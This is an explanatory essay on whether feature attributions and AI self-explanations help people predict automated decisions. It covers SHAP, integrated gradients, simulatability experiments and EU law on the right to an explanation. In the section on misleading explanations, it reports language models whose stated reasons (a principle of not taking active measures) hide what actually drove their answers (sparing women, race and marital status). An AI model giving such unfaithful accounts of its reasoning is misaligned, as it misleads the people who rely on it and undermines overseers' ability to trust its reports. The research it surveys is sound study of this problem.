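Sensitivity and specificity are defined by the worst cases, so the theorem doesn't rule out that attributions are useful for typical models. If lending models nearly always give higher scores to people with higher incomes, a raise will probably help whatever the attribution is. Whether attributions add anything to such background knowledge has to be tested. In experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, SHAP and integrated gradients often did little better than guessing. The results for integrated gradients depended on the reference input, as one would expect. With a reference income of 49, the applicant can learn roughly how steep the curve is just below her own income, while a reference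 of 20 gives the average slope over the whole range from 20 to her income.

The theorem limits what people can infer from attribution methods that satisfy its two conditions, as SHAP and integrated gradients do. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) incorrectly summarizes it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable conditions.

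Bilodeau and colleagues advise people to define the question they want to answer and then test it directly on the model. Such questions include what would get someone a better outcome and whether a model relies on a spurious feature. To find out what a raise of 10 would do, the bank can enter an income of 60 and read the score. That single run distinguishes A from B, which studying the attribution could not do. If the applicant expects to earn between 50 and 60, eleven runs cover every whole number in that range.

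Answering a vague question directly can require running the model on many inputs. If an applicant asks "What could I change?" and there are ten features with five possible values each, there are nearly ten million combinations. A computer could run them all, but somebody would then have to summarize the results, and the summary could also mislead. Applicants also usually can't run the bank's model themselves. The advice to ask direct questions therefore works best for engineers and auditors, or for applicants whose bank will answer questions about specific changes.

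### Interactions, impossible applicants and reference points

Real models have many features, so attributions can mislead in more ways. For example, they average away interactions between features. Suppose the lender that uses the lower of two ratings assesses an applicant with 1 for both income and job record. Her score and SHAP values (0.5 and 0.5) are the same as those of the applicant with 1 for income and 3 for job record. Yet raising the income rating to 2 would double the second applicant's score and would not change the score of the first, whose job rating is also 1.

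*Aumann-SHAP* (2026) tries to address this by explaining the move from an applicant's actual details to a specified alternative and breaking down the joint effects along the way. It notes that an earlier method of this kind always splits joint effects equally among the features involved. The proposal is sensible, but somebody must first specify the alternative, and the bank could then run the model on it directly.

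Another cause is that SHAP needs outputs for applicants with missing features, and most models can't process an application with blanks in it. Sarpong and Commey describe two common ways to fill them. The "marginal" method replaces an unknown feature with values from reference applicants, whatever the known features are. This can produce a 20-year-old with thirty years in one job. The training data contained nobody like that, so the model's output may be arbitrary, but SHAP still includes it in the average. The "conditional" method uses only values from people who resemble the applicant on the known features. This avoids impossible applicants, but the values are harder to estimate. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional values, then suggest simplifying the calculation by assuming that the features are independent, which makes the values marginal.

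The choice between marginal and conditional values can change which features get the credit. Suppose model A uses only income, but the bank also records a pay grade that always reveals a person's income. With marginal values, income gets +0.30 and pay grade gets 0. With conditional values, whichever feature comes first gets the full +0.30 and the other gets 0, so each averages +0.15. Both pairs sum to +0.30. Someone who saw only the conditional values might expect a promotion without a raise to improve the score, but it wouldn't, because the model doesn't use pay grade.

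Even a correct attribution to a feature the model uses can mislead people about the world. *Explainable AI needs formalization* summarizes research showing that popular methods, including SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients, give importance to "suppressor" variables, which have no statistical association with the outcome the model is meant to predict. For example, recorded incomes might include random one-off bonuses that have nothing to do with repayment. A good model would subtract the bonus to recover regular income, so the bonus would get a negative attribution. This attribution describes the model accurately and helps people predict its behaviour, but a loan officer might wrongly conclude from it that people with bonuses are bad borrowers.

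The third cause is the reference point. If model A is a straight line, the applicant's income gets +0.30 compared with an income of 20, +0.10 compared with 40 and −0.10 compared with 60. All three are correct. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a neutral reference with a score near zero, such as a black image for a network that recognizes objects, but there is no obvious equivalent for a loan applicant. The bank could compare her with the average applicant, the average successful one or somebody just above the threshold, and only the last is clearly about what she lacks. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which studies networks that detect floods in radar images, also finds that such choices strongly affect the result, even within one method. It cites researchers who recommend choosing a reference to suit the purpose of the explanation.

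Sarpong and Commey say papers using attributions should report all these choices, and they propose a ten-item checklist. They also cite evidence that people can manipulate explanations while hardly changing a model's predictions.

### Randomization tests

A method could also fail more crudely, by producing explanations that have little to do with the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output towards the input, and checked whether the saliency maps changed. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95% of the wrong labels. If a map looks the same for this network as for the one trained on the correct labels, it can't be showing what the original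 network learned about how images relate to labels.

Plain gradients and GradCAM passed, while Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the shapes in a picture without using a trained network. The result for integrated gradients was mixed. After the researchers randomized many layers, the bird was still visible in the map, and the ranking of pixels by size of attribution stayed similar. But the signs of the attributions were scrambled, and when the researchers included them, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately.

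Later work made the tests look less decisive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. On tasks designed so that only one of several objects determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed as well. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a map of pure noise scores very well, because it never resembles the original map. They also argued that a faithful map should partly survive randomization. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, randomizing the layers above them can't make that surface affect the output. In their experiments, Guided Backpropagation did badly on the randomization tests but was better than integrated gradients at identifying regions whose removal changed the output.

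Sarpong and Commey still treat passing the test as necessary but not sufficient. They are clearly right that it isn't sufficient, since integrated gradients can depend on every weight in a network and still give +0.30 for both model A and model B. They are also right that it is necessary if they mean only that an explanation must depend on the model, but Binder and colleagues' argument suggests that a low score doesn't prove an explanation is independent of the model.

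### When methods disagree

An engineer who can't settle a question with one attribution might compute several and see whether they agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always compared several attributions, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They minded when the methods differed on the top features, the order of those features or their signs, but not when only the numbers differed, because the methods use different scales. One participant had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

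Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets and found that disagreement was common across different types of model. They also showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

Later research has explained much of this disagreement without removing it. *GRANITE* (2026) traces it to how a method fills in missing features and how it treats interactions, then looks for regions of the input space where explanations agree. The lender's two ratings and the pay grade are examples of these two choices. On this view, methods that disagree may each correctly answer a slightly different question. An engineer who knows which question she has can pick the method that answers it, and shouldn't need to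 take a vote among methods.

A vote among attribution methods might not help anyway. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP with integrated gradients and two simpler methods on features inside a language model, and also measured the effects of changing those features directly. Closer agreement among the methods did not mean closer agreement with the measured effects. Most of the associations between attributions and effects were not significant after statistical correction. The attributions were good at detecting sentiment inserted into a text but failed to locate deletions.

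Other recent papers find that explanations differ between models even when the explanation method is the same. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same prediction. Across 20 datasets, 76.8% of the pairs differed in at least one of their three most important features, and 8.0% shared none of them. In a case study on census data, sex was sometimes among the top three for one type of model but not the other, so an auditor's finding could depend on which of two agreeing models the company used.

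Even retraining the same kind of model can change its attributions. *Signal or noise?* trained electrocardiogram classifiers from different random starting points. All were accurate, but their attribution maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. The paper relates this to the principle that functionally equivalent models should get the same attributions. But models are functionally equivalent only if they give the same output for every input, and similar accuracy doesn't guarantee that. The maps may differ because the networks rely on different features.

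*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves this for features that carry nearly the same information. Suppose one accurate model relies mainly on income and another, equally accurate, relies mainly on pay grade. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to put income first for one and pay grade first for the other, so it isn't stable across equally good models. The only way to keep it stable without being unfaithful is to leave the two features unranked, which makes it incomplete. The proof takes four lines and has been checked by computer. If a company retrains its model every month, an applicant's "main reason" could therefore change without any change in her file or her score.

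*Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) goes further than most by building known causal relations between features into the attribution. On synthetic data with known effects, it matched those effects better than the methods it was compared with. It could distinguish income from a pay grade that follows from it, if someone knows which causes which. But it still divides up the difference between the model's output for this case and its output for a reference case, so by itself it wouldn't distinguish model A from model B.

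### When dividing a score is enough

Defenders of attribution can reply that the methods were not designed to predict behaviour. An attribution divides the difference between two scores, and both methods do this exactly. Sundararajan and colleagues observe that the sum-to-output property is desirable when people use the score as a quantity, as with a model that sets insurance premiums. If a driver pays 200 more than the reference customer, an insurer may want to split the 200 among her age, her car and her accident record. Integrated gradients matches a method that economists developed for sharing the cost of a project among its users. People can judge whether such a division is fair without using it to predict anything.

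Dividing the score among the features can also be enough for prediction if the model is a weighted sum of its features and the applicant knows this. Each SHAP value is then the feature's weight times the feature's distance from its reference value, so she can work out the weight on income and calculate how a raise would change her score. For any other model, she needs the score at the higher income.

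## Whether explanations help people predict a system: the experiments

The impossibility theorem for feature attributions does not settle whether explanations are useful in practice. Researchers have to test this by giving people explanations and counting how often they correctly predict the system's behaviour.

An explanation can contain information that predicts a system's behaviour, help a person predict that behaviour, or improve the person's decisions. These three results are easy to confuse, but evidence for one isn't evidence for the other two.

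### How a simulation test works

In Doshi-Velez and Kim's forward simulation test, a person predicts the system's output for a given input. In their counterfactual version, the person looks for a change to the input that would alter the output. In most recent studies, however, researchers supply the change and ask what the system would do. For example, a participant might learn that the bank's network refused a woman who owes 14,000, and then predict what it would decide if she owed 9,000.

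The score means little by itself. If the network refuses 70 of every 100 applicants, someone who always answers "refused" is right 70% of the time. If people who have read explanations are right 75% of the time, the explanations may have added only five percentage points. Researchers therefore need a comparison group that answers the same questions without explanations. Some instead have the same people answer twice, first without explanations and then with them, but people might improve on a second look anyway.

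An explanation can also reveal the answer. A participant who sees "debts too high" beside a new application can predict a refusal without understanding the network. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by dividing the test into three phases. The participant first reads a description of the task, then studies examples of the system's outputs with explanations, and finally predicts outputs for new inputs without seeing explanations. Counterfactual tests avoid most of the problem because the explanation is about the original input and the participant has to apply it to a different one.

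A third complication is that participants may know how to do the task themselves. If a system is right 95% of the time, a person who always gives the right answer will correctly predict 95% of its outputs without knowing anything about the system. One remedy is to choose test inputs so that the system was wrong on half of them, which means that always giving the right answer scores only 50%.

### What people could predict

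Unlike Kulesza and colleagues' study of a song recommender, *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) asked people to predict a system's outputs. It used both kinds of simulation test, on text and tabular data, and collected more than 2,000 predictions. The study compared five kinds of explanation and found clear evidence of a benefit in very few cases. LIME helped people predict a model's outputs on tabular data, and explanations based on typical examples helped in counterfactual tests. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones had helped.

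Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested attribution maps for image classifiers on 1,150 people. The maps made it easier to notice that a classifier was relying on the background of a picture, as the wolf classifier relied on snow, but they didn't help people understand a classifier's failures on a broad collection of photographs. A map can show that a classifier is relying on the wrong part of a picture, but it is less useful when the classifier relies on the right part and still gets the answer wrong.

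A more recent study gave people explanations that a language model had written about its own answers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) recruited 28 volunteers and described GPT-4 to them as a "robot". The volunteers saw a yes-or-no question and the robot's answer, and had to predict its answer to a follow-up question. Language models wrote some of the follow-ups, and the rest came from controlled edits, such as changing "Do all birds fly?" to "Do some birds fly?"

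The volunteers predicted 61.4% of the answers correctly without explanations and 63.4% with them. There were about 700 predictions in each condition, so the difference was about 14 correct predictions, which could easily be chance. But their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. People's accuracy fell slightly for one of the seven kinds of follow-up question and didn't change for another, although the paper's abstract describes the improvement as consistent. When the follow-up reversed an assumption in the original question, people were right only 36% of the time without an explanation and 40% with one, both below the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

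The volunteers' notes suggest why the explanations helped only sometimes. People did well when the explanation stated a rule they could apply directly to the follow-up. One explanation mentioned programmes that provide eligible students with school lunches, and a volunteer used this to work out the robot's view on how many students are guaranteed a lunch. But an explanation could distract people who would otherwise have been right. After reading one that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, a volunteer reasoned that the robot would judge police officers to be in danger, but the comparison, though plausible, didn't determine the robot's answer.

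The large rise in confidence may leave people worse off than before they read the explanation. Because they are surer of their predictions, they see less reason to check them, even though the predictions are hardly more accurate.

### Language models that explain themselves

A language model can explain its answer to almost any question in fluent prose, which is more convenient than a heat map or a list of weights. But it may produce the explanation by imitating the reasons people usually give, much as the imaginary program that wrote the bank's refusal letters did.

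In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps people predict its other answers. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. Chen and colleagues measured precision, meaning how often a model's answers to related questions matched what people inferred from its explanation. Precision was low, and explanations that people found more plausible were not more precise. Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore not produce explanations that predict its behaviour.

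That study used models that are now old, and it had no comparison without explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) added this comparison and tested 18 newer models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Six of its seven datasets contained records of people, for tasks such as predicting heart disease, diabetes, income or whether an employee would resign. The seventh contained moral dilemmas for self-driving cars.

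For each record, the researchers wrote a short description, asked the model a question with two possible answers, and had it explain its choice. They then looked in the same dataset for another record that differed in at most two features. Using real records avoided impossible people, such as a woman in her thirties who reached menopause after 40. The dilemmas had no fixed features, so the researchers paired scenarios that had the same types of character in different numbers. Five language models then predicted how the first model would answer for the second record. They predicted once from only the first record and the model's answer, and once with the explanation as well. The researchers used 1,000 pairs of questions from each dataset, or 7,000 in total.

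If A₀ is the predictors' accuracy without explanations and A₁ is their accuracy with them, the normalized simulatability gain is

(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

The denominator is the largest possible improvement. If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30, so the explanations reduced the number of errors by 30%. A rise from 0.90 to 0.93 also gives 0.03/0.10 = 0.30. Dividing by this maximum makes it easier to compare models that differ in how predictable they are without explanations, but the measure becomes unstable when few errors are left to remove. If accuracy is already 0.98, one more percentage point counts as a gain of 0.50.

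Without explanations, the predictors were right between 64% and 75% of the time, depending on the model. Explanations raised this by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalized gain of 11.0% to 36.5%. The smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, had the lowest gain, but larger models didn't always have higher gains. Claude Opus 4.5 had a gain of 28.4%, compared with 33.8% for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The gain varied widely by topic. Across all the models, it was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, the gain for Gemma 3 12B was −30.4%, meaning that the predictors made more errors when they had its explanations. Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable, because a model that doesn't always answer the same question the same way can't be predicted perfectly. But Mayne and colleagues estimated that a perfect predictor could have achieved a gain of 77.8% for Qwen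 3 32B, compared with the actual gain of 35.6%.

### When every predictor was wrong

In about 5–15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation left all five predictors with the wrong answer. The rate was 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B and around 7% for the most capable models.

One of these cases was a dilemma that Mayne and colleagues gave to GPT-5.2. A self-driving car could continue straight ahead and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. The model chose to continue. It explained that the numbers were equal, so it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. From this explanation, a reader would expect the model to continue even if the men and women changed places, but it then chose to swerve, which again killed the men. Both answers fit a rule of sparing the women, which the explanation didn't mention. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation for the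 same question.

The bank's applicants could face the same problem. An explanation that cites a respectable general principle may be easy to understand and apply, yet be wrong about what would change the decision. Nobody could have discovered this from the first answer alone.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five predictors were wrong after seeing it, but some of those predictors may have been wrong without it too. The 5–15% is therefore an upper limit on how often an explanation changed all five predictions from right to wrong. The figure also leaves out explanations that misled three or four predictors.

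On average, changing someone's education or occupation in the income task made a misleading explanation more likely, but changing a sensitive characteristic (race, sex or age) did not. In one case, however, Claude Sonnet 4.5's explanation mentioned neither race nor marital status, even though changing both changed its prediction.

### What model judges can do without an explanation

Mayne and colleagues used language models as predictors because human studies on this scale would be extremely expensive. But a language model used in place of a person (a "judge") may succeed for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, re-tested the three-phase method and found two ways this can happen.

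The first is that the judge simply does the task. In one of their tests, a classifier guessed people's professions from short biographies, and the judge had to predict its guesses. The researchers also tested judges with only a description of the task and the names of the classes, without explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour. Judges still scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Since the classifier was wrong on half of the test inputs, a judge that always named the correct class would have scored 0.5. A score of 0.7 means the judge also matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, presumably because different models tend to find the same inputs confusing.

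Adding explanations changed the judges' predictions very little, and the content of the explanations could also matter little. For the class "dentist", one method gave the sensible description "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth", while another gave "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" as evidence against the class. Both methods had the same average score, 0.712, on biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons. The clearest gains from explanations came on a harder task, where judges had to distinguish emotions as similar as anger and annoyance.

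To try to stop judges from doing the task themselves, researchers can replace the class names with labels such as "Class_0" and "Class_1". The judge then has to learn what the labels mean from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues tested this setup with an invented explanation that only names the predicted class, for example by pairing "Class_0" with the concept "surgeon". This reveals what the label means but nothing about how the classifier works. It still outscored all the real methods, so an explanation may score well with anonymous labels because it reveals what they mean. Hiding the class names within the explanations wouldn't fully solve this, because a synonym or description could still reveal them.

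The researchers hypothesize that judges rely mostly on their own knowledge of the task, but they don't claim to have shown that judges ignore explanations. Their judges had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering, so stronger judges might behave differently.

### How much of this applies to Mayne and colleagues

The comparison without explanations deals with the first objection fairly well. A predictor that knows about heart disease has that knowledge in both conditions, so it raises accuracy in both and isn't counted in the gain. Assuming that the model would give the right answer also wouldn't have been a good strategy, because the models were often wrong. On the six datasets with known answers, GPT-5.2 was right about 67% of the time and Gemma 3 1B only 39%.

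Leaking labels wasn't a problem either, since Mayne and colleagues never hid the labels. But an explanation can supply knowledge about the task that the predictor lacked. For instance, it might include the fact that a particular kind of chest pain often accompanies heart disease. That fact would help a predictor anticipate any competent model's answers, whether or not it was the real reason for this model's answer. Comparing predictions made with and without explanations can't separate that kind of help from information about the model itself.

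Mayne and colleagues ran another experiment that partly can. They replaced each model's explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer to the same question. The gains below are averages for the top three models in each family.

| Family | Gain with the model's own explanation | Gain with another model's explanation | Difference in percentage points |
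|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The models' own explanations were better in every family, and the researchers take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the borrowed explanations kept about 88–95% of the gain, so an outsider who had seen the question and the answer could have written most of what helped the predictors. The full gain of 11.0–36.5% therefore isn't a measure of self-knowledge. The original explanations may still be true, since two models may give the same answer for the same reason.

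Some of the gain may also come from correcting a bias in the predictors. Without explanations, they predicted too often that the model would change its answer. When the answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change 17–39% of the time, depending on the predictor. With explanations, this fell to 12–20%. Mayne and colleagues reasonably count this as a useful correction, but any text that made the first answer sound well-founded might have had a similar effect. A paragraph that only repeated the answer at greater length would be a good control.

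The gain also depends on the predictor. Explanations added about 5 percentage points for the two strongest predictors, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, and 11 to 12 for the other three. The difference remains after normalization, with gains of about 24% for the strongest two and 33–36% for the others. Perhaps the stronger predictors could already work out some of the information in the explanations.

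None of these experiments shows that people would benefit as much. Hong and Roth also gave their test to two model judges. The stronger judge's accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points and the weaker one's by about 30, compared with 2 for the human volunteers. The judges first decided whether they could infer an answer at all, so some of their improvement may come from guessing more often. On the questions that people had answered, a judge's predictions matched the human ones only about 60% of the time, compared with about half if both had guessed "yes" or "no" at random. So Mayne and colleagues have good evidence that self-explanations contain predictive information, but whether people can use it is mostly untested.

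### The form of the explanation

A judge can still be useful for comparing kinds of explanation under the same conditions. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared feature attributions with explanations that models wrote themselves. Three open models answered questions about short passages, which the researchers grouped into 1,204 pairs, each about the same passage. Some questions had no answer in the passage, and the models were supposed to recognize this. GPT-5 mini, the judge, predicted each model's exact answer to the second question in a pair, with and without an explanation of that model's answer to the first.

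The researchers turned the attributions into sentences, for example that the model relied mainly on a particular part of the passage. They also had another language model rewrite some of these sentences more fluently. The table shows the change in how often the judge's prediction exactly matched the model's answer, as a range over the three models.

| Explanation | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
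| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | +18.4 to +24.0 |
| The most influential sentence | +9.9 to +16.9 |
| The most influential sentence and words within it | +8.1 to +8.9 |
| The model's explanation after the answer | +2.8 to +4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten in fluent prose | +1.7 to +2.4 |
| The most influential word | −1.1 to +0.6 |

Attributions often name a single word, but this was useless to the judge. A word such as "founded" could be a correct attribution and still give the judge almost no information without its context. Rewriting the attributions didn't make them more useful either, so fluency is again a poor guide to how useful an explanation is.

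Step-by-step reasoning probably did well because it often revealed what the model had detected in the passage. One question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, but the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine. Without an explanation, the judge predicted that the model would give a date. After seeing the model's reasoning, which included the mismatch, the judge correctly predicted no answer. In another case, the reasoning led the judge to predict no answer, but the model gave a name.

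Much of this help also came from information about the passage rather than about the model. Llama 3's reasoning improved predictions of Llama 3's answers by 24.0 points, and predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points.

Mayne and colleagues got the opposite result for reasoning. With the Qwen 3 models, the explanation that users see helped predictors more than the reasoning the model wrote beforehand. The useful parts of the reasoning may have been harder to find, because it averaged 722 words and the explanation 135. The tasks also differed. A record of the model's search is valuable when the answer depends on whether a passage contains some fact, but a short statement of what mattered may be better when the answer depends on how the model weighs a patient's age against her blood pressure. Developers can't assume the best format for one task will be the best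 for another.

### Whether people make better decisions

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, uses "utility" for how much an explanation helps people achieve their goal, and treats it as separate from faithfulness and plausibility. That goal may be to predict the system, but more often it is to make a good decision about a loan, a diagnosis or a price. Prediction alone isn't enough for that, because a loan officer who can predict the bank's model perfectly still has to decide when to overrule it.

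Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, found that people can get better at predicting a model without making better use of it. In experiments with 3,800 participants, people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some versions of the model used two features and others eight, and some showed the calculation while others hid it, but all made the same predictions. People who saw the calculation with only two features were best at predicting the model's output, but they did not follow its advice more closely when that would have helped them. People who saw the calculation were also worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, perhaps because they had too much information.

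This result complicates the case for replacing black boxes with readable models. Rudin argues that people can find faults in a model they can read. A doctor might notice, for example, that asthma subtracts points from a risk score. But that doctor is examining the model itself and has time to think about each rule. Someone who has to price one apartment after another may be so busy following the arithmetic that she fails to notice when an apartment is unusual. The best explanation for auditing a model may therefore be a poor one to show people during everyday use.

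Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, tested a different decision, choosing the more accurate of two models. Ribeiro and colleagues had found that LIME helped people do this with two versions of the message sorter. Dinu and colleagues gave a similar choice to 796 people recruited online. Both models predicted the prices of Airbnb listings in New York, but the researchers had trained one on listings from Los Angeles, so it did worse. Each participant made ten choices after seeing bar charts of the features that supposedly mattered to each model.

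One group got a placebo, bar charts of random numbers that looked just like the real charts. The others saw SHAP values or the weights of a ridge or lasso model, two kinds of linear model that many researchers consider easy to interpret. The researchers also used two versions of the data, one with 19 features and one with 27.

| Explanation | Correct choices, 19 features | Correct choices, extra features | Overall |
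|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
| Lasso | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| Ridge | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |

With the extra features, people who saw SHAP values were right 69.5% of the time, 19.5 points better than guessing. But people who saw a placebo of random numbers were right 60.2% of the time, so SHAP's real advantage was probably closer to 9 points. On the same data, people who saw ridge weights did 13.5 points worse than those who saw random numbers, even though the weights accurately described a simple model.

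Participants couldn't have worked out which model was better from random numbers, so they must have used something else or been lucky. Dinu and colleagues suspect that many picked the model with the smaller error on the listing in front of them, despite instructions not to. That strategy would have given the right answer for five of the ten listings in the first version of the data and six of the ten in the second, which is close to the placebo group's results.

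The number of features shown made no detectable difference to how well people chose the more accurate of two models. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people could simulate a model better when it used fewer features. The two results are compatible, because someone can follow a two-feature model more easily without being better at judging how accurate it is. Dinu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only novices on this choice, and experts might have used the charts better.

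An explanation can improve decisions without being true, as Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary word-highlighting system illustrates. It can also contain accurate information without improving decisions, as in the trial where heat maps contained evidence of a model's bias but clinicians still followed its bad advice. A bank that wants its loan officers to catch the network's mistakes would therefore have to give them some mistaken predictions and count how many they catch, with and without the explanation. Neither a high simulatability score nor the officers' own opinion of the explanation could replace that test.

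## What the law requires when an automated decision is explained

Companies often have a legal duty to explain automated decisions, even if the explanations do little to help people predict the system. In the European Union, this duty comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data. In the United States, lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Neither the GDPR nor the US requirement calls for an explanation that would let someone predict the system's next decision.

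### A phone contract for ten euros a month

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known in the court documents as CK. It relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and the Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide it. The company argued that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell CK more than it already had.

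The company had sent CK a score and explained that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". That information suggested that her credit standing was very good, although the operator had refused her because it was supposedly poor. An Austrian federal court ruled in 2019 that the company had not explained enough. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing that decision, then turned down her request to enforce it, although the company had told her nothing new. CK challenged the city in Vienna's administrative court, which referred the legal questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union. The Court of Justice decided them in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

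The right applies to decisions that a company bases solely on automated processing. Dun & Bradstreet had only supplied a score, and the operator had refused the contract. But the same Court had held in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it.

### Why a formula is not enough

The Court reasoned that people need to understand the reasons for an automated decision to effectively exercise their GDPR rights to express their view of it and contest it. It concluded that they have "a genuine right to an explanation". This settled a long dispute among lawyers. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi had argued in 2017 that the GDPR contained no such right.

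A company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to someone's data, in a concise and intelligible form. The Court held that merely handing over a complex formula would not meet this requirement, and neither would a detailed description of every step. The printout of the bank's network would therefore fail. The company can't excuse itself by pointing out that its system is complicated, because the person must still be able to understand which of their data it used. (The Court's objection was to formulas that are complex. A list of three rules might well be concise and intelligible enough to serve as its own explanation.)

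The Court also suggested that Dun & Bradstreet could tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, but it left the Vienna court to decide whether that explanation would be enough. This is close to a counterfactual, which Wachter and colleagues had proposed partly as a way to comply with the GDPR without opening the black box.

A counterfactual can be useful even if the person can't act on it. An expert appointed by the Vienna court listed date of birth, address and sex among the data used in CK's assessment. If she learned that she would have got the phone contract at another address, she probably wouldn't move house to get it, but she would have a strong reason to contest the decision.

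### Whether CK could check the explanation

The ruling is more detailed about intelligibility than about accuracy. An explanation has to describe what the company "actually applied", so it has to be sound. An explanation taken from a proxy describes the proxy's principles, and a court might reject it for that reason even if the proxy's outputs nearly always matched the real ones. But the Court didn't discuss proxies or set any limit on how often an explanation may be wrong. It also required very little coverage, because CK is entitled to understand her own result, but the explanation needn't cover how the company would assess her next year or how it assesses anyone else.

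CK can check her personal data for mistakes, because the GDPR gives her separate access to it, but checking the explanation is harder. The Vienna court's expert had proposed giving her the formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after CK's. The list matters because many different formulas could produce CK's score, so she can't tell from her score alone whether the company has given her the one it used. If the list included the data behind each score, she could check whether the formula also produced other people's scores.

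The Court didn't adopt the expert's proposal as a minimum standard. The Vienna court had warned that if people couldn't verify explanations, companies could provide false ones and the right to an explanation would be useless. That remains a concern, because CK found out that something was wrong from a contradiction between the company's information and the refusal. Few applicants will have such an obvious contradiction to point to, and a false explanation that agreed with the refusal would have been much harder to detect. If the Vienna court confirms that the real profile differed from the one CK received, Dun & Bradstreet will have to explain the difference.

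Under the Court's ruling, a company can't use trade secrecy as a reason to tell an applicant nothing, though she may receive only part of the information. Austrian law had, as a rule, denied people access to their data if it would reveal a business secret. The Court held that EU law rules out such a general exclusion, because someone has to weigh the interests in each case. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much of it the applicant may have.

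### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right may not apply when a person makes the final decision. If a loan officer considers the network's score and then refuses the loan, the bank could argue that it didn't base the decision solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that an organization takes "on the basis of" an AI system's output, so it can apply even if a person was involved.

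Under *Article 86*, as published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, anyone can ask for an explanation if the decision has legal effects on them, or affects them to a similar degree, and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization that used the system, not the company that built it, must explain clearly what role the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. An applicant could learn, for example, that the officer followed the network's score, or overruled it because of a missing document.

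The right covers the "high-risk" systems listed in the Act's Annex III, except safety components of critical infrastructure. The annex, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes systems that assess creditworthiness, except those that detect fraud. It also includes systems that select job applicants, decide who is admitted to a university, assess eligibility for public benefits, or price life and health insurance.

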